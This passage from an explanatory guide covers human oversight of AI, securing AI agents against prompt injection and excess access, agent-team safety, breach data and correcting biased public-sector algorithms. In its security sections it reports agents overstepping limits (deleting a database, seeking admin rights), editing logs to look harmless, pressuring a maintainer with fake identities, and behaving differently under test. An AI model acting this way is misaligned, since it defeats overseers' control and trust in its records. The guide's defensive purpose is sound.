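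None of those experiments directly compared people with and without feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. People can also miss errors despite getting feedback. In two experiments, doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The doctors could see who recovered, which was enough to discover the mistake, but DHInsights reports that they kept to the AI's classification. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that the medicine had no effect.

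An employer can give recruiters some feedback by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. The European professionals asked for feedback and clearer guidance on when to override.

#### Dividing the work

An organisation can divide work between people and AI according to what each does better, instead of having a person check everything the AI does. In the October 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations with some division of labour did better, both relative to people alone and relative to whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. This is a correlation across studies, and only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks in advance. The Swedish screening programme, for example, divided the work by reserving a second radiologist for the riskiest scans.

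*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and otherwise gave its predictions too little weight. Reviewers may therefore do little real checking when they are sent confident predictions, which is another reason to concentrate review on doubtful cases and a random sample of the rest.

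The bank can test a remedy on its own recruiters by randomly assigning half of them to record a view of each application before seeing its score. It can give both halves the same test applications and compare how many errors each half catches, how often it wrongly overrides the score, and how long it takes.

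## Limiting security risks from AI tools and agents

An AI agent may do far more damage before anyone checks its work than a recruiter who misses a tool's mistake about one applicant. One agent, for example, deleted PocketOS's database and backups. Organisations therefore have to limit what their AI tools can access and do, as well as check what the tools produce.

### Where the risks come from

The simplest risk is that staff paste confidential data into a tool the organisation has not approved, a practice often called shadow AI. The organisation may have no contract that stops the supplier from keeping the data or training a model on it. If attackers later break into the supplier's systems, the organisation may not know it has lost anything.

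Agents add a risk called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an outsider can hide instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. The model may follow them as if its user had written them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends filtering inputs but says this will probably solve only part of the problem.

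The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its access. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. An agent with too much access can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

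Bought-in components, such as plug-ins, connectors and models, add their own flaws. Vercel's attackers got in through another firm's AI tool. A supplier's security certificate offers limited reassurance, as the Paradox.ai case also showed. In August 2026 Beacon, whose customer database software serves more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, told them to assume that an intruder had downloaded all their data. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that Beacon held both ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials Plus certificates.

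### Controls, from approved tools to a response plan

#### Approved tools and data rules

People use unapproved tools because the tools are useful, so a ban works better if the organisation also offers an approved alternative. The organisation should specify which data staff may put into each tool. For example, it might let staff use any approved assistant for published material, but allow customer records only in tools whose contracts forbid training on that data. Staff should not put passwords or access keys into any assistant. The system inventory can record which data each tool may receive.

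#### Separate identities and least access

Each agent needs its own account. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* points out that many agents use an employee's or another system's login, which makes it hard to tell who did what. The account should have only the access that the task requires, and its credentials should expire quickly. The software should also check permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission checked only when the agent started.

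An agent at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt, but the check would have been unnecessary if the agent's account had been unable to assign such roles.

#### Limits on what the agent can do without approval

The organisation should sort an agent's possible actions by how much harm they could cause and how easily staff could undo them. The agent can take low-harm, reversible actions alone, needs a person's approval for actions that are more harmful or harder to undo, and has no technical means of taking the most dangerous ones. The system's designers or operators should set these limits, and the agent should have no influence over when it needs approval.

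The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks network connections by default. A spending limit is also useful, because an agent that keeps calling a paid service can exceed its budget without triggering a security alert.

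#### Logs

Logs should record the agent's instructions, the material it read, each action it took and each approval. The agent must not be able to change these logs. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with normal safeguards turned off and unrestricted internet access, some agents edited their earlier activity to make it look harmless after people had raised the alarm. Deleting a log should therefore require a person's approval, even when the request arrives as part of routine maintenance.

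#### Testing before release

Testers should run the agent in a sandbox with invented customers and documents that contain hidden instructions, then check both what it did and what it wrote. They should repeat the tests whenever the model, its tools or its access changes. Models can behave differently when they are being tested, so a good result does not justify giving the agent full access at first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access and increasing it in stages.

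#### A response plan

The plan names who can stop the agent and how. Closing a chat window may leave a task running, so staff need to be able to cancel the agent's credentials, cut its network access and block its connection to the model. They also need to preserve the logs, reverse the agent's actions and work out whom to notify. Rehearsing these steps shows how long they take. If an agent can make 100 payments a minute and the team needs 20 minutes to stop it, the organisation has to plan for up to 2,000 wrong payments or limit the agent to fewer payments a minute.

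### When people have to approve every action

Requiring human approval for an AI agent's actions protects an organisation only if the person approving them reads the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

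The company later published figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. A controlled test provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with those of an automated check on the same commands:

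| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Requiring a tester's approval on top of the automated check would have stopped six more commands than the check alone, and 110 would have passed both.

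Anthropic published these figures about its own product to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Among real sessions that its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. That comparison is weaker, because it left out unflagged sessions and users had not been randomly assigned to the two modes. The controlled test is still hard to dismiss, and its result fits the automation bias found in other kinds of human review.

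Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. An employer that relies on approvals should therefore control this setting centrally.

People scrutinise some requests more closely than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, though some of those rejections would have been about preference rather than danger. In the AI Security Institute's tests, agents created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer caught the attempt. The maintainer was reviewing one contribution to a familiar project, so this result may not apply to someone answering their fiftieth request of the day. Approval is most likely to work when an organisation reserves it for a few important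 decisions and gives the approver time to check them.

The automated check has limits too. It let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running with the check. But even if one in 25 such scenarios could succeed, a set of 72 would contain no successful ones about 5% of the time. The firm had also developed the attacks against an older model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one.

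### An agent that reads customer email and issues refunds

Suppose an online shop receives 500 refund requests a day by email and wants an agent to handle them. The five countries' agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, their advice rules out this agent, because it handles customers' data and money. A cautious shop would have the agent prepare refunds for staff to issue. A shop that lets the agent issue refunds itself could set the permissions as follows.

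1. **Reading.** The agent can read the refund mailbox and no other. It can look up only orders that belong to the sender's account, after ordinary software has confirmed who the sender is.
2. **Paying.** The agent cannot use the payment system directly. It submits an order number and an amount to a small program, which checks that the customer paid for the order, that no one has already refunded it, and that the amount is no higher than the price. The program pays only to the original payment method, so a hidden instruction in an email cannot send money to a new account.
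3. **Writing.** The agent can reply only to the sender and cannot attach files. This limits what it can leak if a hidden instruction asks for other customers' details.
4. **Identity.** The agent has its own account with credentials that expire every hour. It cannot change its own permissions or the logs.

The shop then has to decide which refunds need a person's approval. Assume that 2% of refunds in each price band would be wrong, checking a refund takes three minutes, and staff time costs €25 an hour.

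| Refund | Requests a day | Total value | Wrong refunds (2% of value) | Cost of checking all | Share of wrong refunds, by value, that staff must catch to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €40 | 400 | €8,000 | €160 | €500 | Impossible |
| €40 to €150 | 80 | €6,400 | €128 | €100 | 78% |
| Over €150 | 20 | €6,000 | €120 | €25 | 21% |

Checking the smallest refunds would cost more than all the errors in them. For checks on the middle band to pay for themselves, staff would have to catch almost four-fifths of the errors, which is a lot to expect. The shop therefore sets the approval threshold at €150, which leaves 20 approvals a day. For these checks to pay for themselves, staff would still have to catch 21% of the errors, more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed on a different task, so the shop should occasionally plant a wrong refund to see whether staff catch it.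 The approver should see the order and delivery records, not just the agent's summary, because a hidden instruction could have distorted the summary.

The threshold does not stop someone from making many small false claims. Refunds of up to €150 normally total €14,400 a day, so the shop caps unapproved refunds at €20,000 a day and at two per customer each month. If the agent reaches the daily cap, it stops and staff take over, so it can wrongly pay out at most €20,000 a day without approval, whatever the model does.

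Before launch, the shop tests the agent with invented emails, some containing hidden instructions. For the first two weeks, the agent only drafts refunds, and staff compare its drafts with their own decisions. The head of customer service owns the system, and a security officer can cancel its credentials at any time. If the logs show that staff approve every large refund within seconds, the approval threshold is no longer an effective safeguard.

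### Responsibility in teams of agents

Organisations also divide work among several agents. One might read emails, another check orders and a third make payments. Each can do its part correctly while none checks the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

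In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how far to put safety ahead of cost.

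With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, software built by a team of agents had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a better model makes a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

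On the sepsis task, the teams using Mythos Preview ran the finished software on real data less often than single agents did. They also found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers allowed for these three behaviours. This supports their explanation, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. The link was weaker in the news task.

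The researchers then tried several remedies. The table shows how much some of them raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team:

| Remedy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be due to chance) |
| Written safety specification from the project manager | 15 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 |

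Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file in it. Combining a safety lead with a specification was also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for one model.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they measured the safety of what the teams built, not how well the teams resisted attacks. Their remedy also conflicts with the principle of least access, because an attacker would most want to control an agent that can change every file. An organisation could let the safety lead read everything and block a release without letting it edit other agents' work, but the experiment did not test this arrangement. A named person must still be accountable for the team's actions.

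### What NIST, the UK code and OWASP add

NIST is adapting its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which NIST (2025) opened for comment until 30 January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI, so its scope is wider than an organisation's own tools. In mid-2026 NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the comments as under review, so organisations that use the draft should expect changes.

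The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Its 13 principles cover everything from design to the disposal of data and models, which teams can easily forget when they move to a newer tool. The European standards body ETSI has since published a standard based on the code, EN 304 223, which buyers can cite in contracts.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has a top ten for applications built on language models (2025) and another for agents (2026). The categories in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* include hijacked goals, flawed components, false information planted in an agent's memory, insecure messages between agents, and people's misplaced trust in agents. OWASP also proposes a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs. This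 goes further than giving it only the access it needs. A refund agent may need access to the payment program without needing the freedom to decide on large refunds by itself.

An organisation can use the OWASP list to look for weaknesses in a particular agent, and the UK code or the NIST profile to check its wider security programme. But it has to use its own figures to set limits such as the shop's €150 threshold.

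### What breach figures show

IBM, which sells security products, publishes the best-known figures. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. More than 20% of organisations reported a breach that targeted their AI models or applications, according to IBM (2026). The main causes were in the systems around the AI. IBM Japan's *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026) attributes 27% of these breaches to compromised applications, plug-ins and the interfaces that connect programs, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. If these figures are right, ordinary security work on accounts and connections deserves at least as much attention as the model.

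IBM estimated in its 2025 report that shadow AI, the use of AI tools by staff without approval, added an average of $670,000 to the cost of a breach (reported in Blake, 2026, *IBM Data Puts $670K Premium on Shadow AI Breach Costs*). Organisations where staff use many unapproved tools may also be larger or have weaker security in general, so banning those tools would not necessarily save that amount.

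The 2025 edition also found that 97% of organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. This sounds like proof that the controls work, but it depends on how many other organisations lacked them too. Take 1,000 firms, of which 100 suffer a breach and 97 of those 100 have no controls:

| | Firms without controls | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls |
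|---|---|---|---|
| Controls are rare | 970 | 97 of 970 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Controls are common | 500 | 97 of 500 (19.4%) | 3 of 500 (0.6%) |

The 97% figure is the same in both cases, but in the first the controls make no difference, and in the second firms without them are 32 times as likely to suffer a breach. Even the second case would not prove that the controls prevented breaches, because firms that have them may be more careful in other ways. A firm that has just suffered a breach may also be more likely to conclude that its controls were inadequate.

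On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. After looking at how attacks succeeded, the NCSC, which has no products to sell, concluded that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following established good practice (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made the attacks faster and cheaper, so a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could be found in minutes.

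This is an expert judgement, not a comparison of organisations with and without the controls, and it concerns outsiders' use of AI more than an organisation's own agents. It also covers only the attacks the NCSC saw. These used tools that were noisy and easy to detect, and the agency warned that future tools might not be. Still, the judgement supports closing unused accounts and protecting access keys first. These steps also make an organisation's agents harder to hijack. In December the NCSC then published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

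## Correcting, monitoring and withdrawing a system

When an audit or a complaint shows that a system is harming people, its owner first has to decide whether to keep using it during the investigation. This depends on how serious the harm is and whether the organisation can undo it. If a bank's CV screener wrongly rejected women, the bank could reopen last month's applications, but it couldn't easily offer the women jobs that other people now hold.

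The investigators then look for the cause, because a correction that works for one fault may do nothing for another.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | The model predicts a poor stand-in for what matters | Collecting a better outcome, then retraining and retesting |
| Reweight or add training data | Past records contain few people from a group, or biased decisions about them | Retraining, often with some loss of accuracy, and a long wait for new data |
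| Constrain the training | The cause is unclear, but the organisation has chosen a fairness measure | Some accuracy, and access to the model and to data on people's groups |
| Adjust the cut-off | The scores are sound, but the cut-off creates the gap | Little money, but more wrong selections or more wrong rejections |
| Pick a less discriminatory model | Several models are about equally accurate | Time to build and test the alternatives |
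| Drop the system | No correction works, or the use was a mistake | The money already spent, and a return to a process that may also be biased |

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others during training. Suppose past investigators labelled 60 of 100 people in group A as suspicious and 40 of 100 in group B. If the label were unrelated to the group, each group would have 50 suspicious cases. A common method weights each case by dividing the expected number of cases with that group and label by the actual number. Suspicious cases then count as 50/60, or 0.83 of a case, in group A and 50/40, or 1.25 cases, in group B. For unsuspicious cases, the weights are 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B. The model therefore learns from data in which both groups are equally likely to be labelled suspicious. This helps if the investigators were biased, but adds an error if the groups actually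 differed.

Constrained training changes what the algorithm tries to achieve. Instead of only minimising its prediction error, it minimises:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, the algorithm ignores the gap, and a higher value lets it make more errors to reduce the gap.

The law restricts some of these methods. US employers may not set different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently on those grounds. EU law allows measures that favour a disadvantaged group only within narrow limits. Changes that apply to everyone, such as removing a proxy or moving the cut-off for all applicants, are legally safer. It is less clear how far a US developer may use race or sex during training if the finished model does not use them. New Haven lost a lawsuit after discarding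 the results of an exam that firefighters had already taken, so an employer should correct its tool before the next applicants apply.

Choosing between models is often the easiest correction. If one version of the screener is 81% accurate with an impact ratio of 0.72, and another is 80.5% accurate with a ratio of 0.88, the bank has little reason to keep the first. A rejected applicant could also cite the second in court as an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact. But the bank needs to test its choice on real applicants, because some of pymetrics' models had adverse impact in use even though the company had removed bias from them before launch.

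### Two corrections that reduced measured bias

The best-known case for changing what an algorithm predicts comes from US health care, where a commercial algorithm helped to decide which patients with complex needs would get extra support. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them and they appeared healthier than they were. They made up 17.7% of the patients who got extra support, and removing the disparity would raise this to an estimated 46.5%.

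The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a calibration check against cost would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost. In a test on patient records, the new version reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%. The test did not measure whether more Black patients got help or became healthier.

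Publicity can also lead companies to correct their products. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and it misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women respectively.

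This suggests that naming the companies helped, but the first audit had no figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how much they improved without being named. Four years later, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) wrote in *Actionable Auditing Revisited* that the real-world effect of such audits was still hard to understand, and that turning them into corporate accountability remained difficult.

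### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam corrected a biased model before using it on live cases, and the bias came back in a different form. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the plan to investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. Investigators could demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

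The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and took most of the precautions that experts recommend:

- It used a type of model whose calculations people can inspect, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode.
- It carried out data-protection and human-rights assessments, and consulted its data protection officer, an independent commission and the consultancy Deloitte.
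- It planned for one employee to check each flagged case, another to investigate and a third to decide, with training against automation bias, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.
- It measured the bias of its own caseworkers, so that it could compare them with the model.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates. The city removed some inputs, including age, at the council's request, but the council still called for the project to end in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify profiling everyone.

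The city's measure of fairness was the number of people wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in their group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the original model with four measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
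| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a disadvantage for Dutch applicants. On the city's own measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

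The city reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap grew in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong, as did the disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat some smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, unfairly.

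In spring and summer 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating.

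The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias test was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports based its analysis on totals the city supplied. It points out that caseworkers no longer did the first screening during the pilot, which makes any comparison with them uncertain.

The pilot was too small to settle whether the model was biased. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a relative gap of 22%, z would be 1.4, which chance could easily produce. With 20% of men and 24.4% of women, the same relative gap, z would be 2.1. An unclear result was still a reason to stop, because the city had set the condition that the model should not discriminate, and the project's manager conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model met it.

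The team wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to having caseworkers flag applicants, although its tests had found them to be biased, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Ending the pilot protected applicants from an unproven model but didn't help those whom caseworkers wrongly flag.

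People who studied the case disagree about its lessons. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than human staff, and expects any solution to involve trial and error. De Zwart thinks the city was solving the wrong problem and suggests using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That would have a practical advantage, because a false alarm would lead to an offer of help instead of an investigation. The researcher Hilde Weerts told Cursor, in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened, so organisations should address its deeper causes instead of relying on technical corrections.

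### Why an audit goes out of date

Smart Check also shows what happens when live cases differ from the training data, a problem known as drift when it develops over time. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a model catches 80% of the cases that need investigation and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications need investigation, it flags 500, of which 400 (80%) need it. If only 70 need investigation, it flags 242, of which 56 (23%) need it.

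A fairness audit or proof may no longer apply when the mix of applicants changes. If a bank starts advertising at universities and attracts many more women without work experience, a screening model that favours experience will select a smaller share of women than it did in the audit, even though the model hasn't changed.

An update to the model can have the same effect immediately. Before accepting a new version, the bank should run it on a saved set of past applications and compare the results with the old version's, for each group and for each person. If both versions select 40% of women but choose different women, the change will only show up in the comparison by person. With a language model, the bank should also repeat this test whenever someone changes the instructions.

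### What to monitor and when to stop

The organisation should choose its figures and limits before launch, as with its measure of fairness. The law sets few of these limits, so the following are only a reasonable starting point for the bank:

| Figure | How often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for each job with enough applicants | Every quarter | Below 0.8 and statistically significant: investigate, and stop using the tool for that job if there is no job-related explanation within 30 days |
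| Experience, education and other inputs, by group | Every month | A shift of more than 10 percentage points since the last audit: repeat the audit |
| Good candidates rejected, from a random sample that recruiters assess without seeing the score | Every quarter | Twice the rate in the last test: stop |
| Overrides, by group and reason | Every month | A sharp rise for one kind of applicant: examine those cases |
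| Complaints and successful appeals | Every week | Two successes with the same cause: look for everyone else affected |
| Model version and instructions | At every change | Any failure on the saved applications: keep the old version |

Checking many jobs every quarter will produce some false alarms, so a low ratio leads first to an investigation. A bank with enough applicants could also use a runtime monitor, whose margin of error accounts for constant checking. If there is evidence of serious harm, the bank should stop using the tool immediately rather than wait for the next quarterly figures.

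Stopping a system works only if the organisation can do the job another way. The bank needs recruiters who still know how to screen CVs, and it should test their decisions for bias too. When it withdraws the tool, it should cut off the software's access to data, keep the records that show who was affected, and reassess those people. Deleting the model too early could prevent the bank from finding out what went wrong.

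### Reporting incidents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of people's rights across EU countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

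The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. Before informing the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. If the bank finds that its screener has unlawfully discriminated against women, it can't wait for the vendor to confirm the problem before reporting it. The bank can write the same deadlines into its contract now, before these duties apply.

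### Notice, explanation and appeal

People can contest a decision only if they know that it was made and what it was based on. In a good notice, the organisation says that it used an automated system, which facts counted most, and how to appeal. An applicant who reads "We found no work experience after March 2024" can point out that the software missed their current job, whereas "Your application scored below our threshold" gives them nothing to dispute.

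Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original decision and has the power to change it. The organisation should suspend any debt collection during the appeal. It should also make sure complaints reach the right office, because the New York helpline told a caller to complain to the employer they were accusing.

Few people appeal, even where most appeals succeed. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US public health insurance, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, according to the health-policy research group KFF. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. Not all of these refusals involved AI. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often. But a low number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are right.

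The Netherlands set up a very large review process to compensate parents whom the tax authority had wrongly treated over childcare benefits. Officials gave each claim a quick first check and later a full review. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that 24% of parents objected to the outcome of the full review in the year to June 2024, and 17% in the following year. Across all the compensation schemes, officials fully upheld 21% of the objections they formally decided and partly upheld another 16%. Nearly half of the completed objections ended without a formal decision, for example because the two sides settled.

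The automatic full review corrected many more cases than objections did. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), it recognised 14,805 parents as victims after the first check had not. Only 92 parents whom the full review turned down later won recognition by objecting. A large difference was likely because the first check was deliberately quick, but parents did not have to object to get the full review. An organisation that expects many errors in its first decisions should therefore review refusals automatically instead of waiting for complaints.

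A right of appeal also needs a deadline that someone enforces. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide within a set time, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 of those instances (79%).

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. Suppose someone was unemployed for six months, correctly reported no income, and earned A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so the person appears to have hidden that income while on benefits. The system then calculated a debt, and the person had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

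Some people won their appeals. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit cases ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, where a loss might have applied to everyone, and continued to average other people's incomes. The New Daily (2023) reports that officials also ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, and that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court found the debt in one case unlawful.

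A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The statement puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which is higher than the number who paid money. The commission also linked the scheme to several suicides.

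According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, Robodebt was part of a package intended to save A$1.5 billion over five years. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, The Conversation reports. Lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. RNZ (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The department could have prevented many of the later debts if it had applied the tribunal's reasoning to everyone in 2017.

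### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of being inaccurate. The authority also treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, and admitted in 2020 that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because of it. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), between 2004 and 2019 the authority stopped benefits to parents and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes.

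*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. One couple's debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Other counts are lower, and the figure does not show how many removals the debts caused.

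The government was warned more than three years before it resigned over the affair in January 2021. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on the harsh treatment of 232 families and urged the authority to compensate them. A parliamentary report in 2020 found that the junior minister then responsible had known about the disproportionate effects and the lack of legal protection (Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)). The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) concludes that the administrative courts, which heard parents' appeals, also knew how devastating the policy was and failed to protect people from it.

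A fairer risk model could have stopped the authority from singling out people with a second nationality, but families would still have had to repay years of benefits over a small error. An organisation that investigates harm therefore has to examine what happens after the model produces a score, as well as how it calculates the score.

### Compensation

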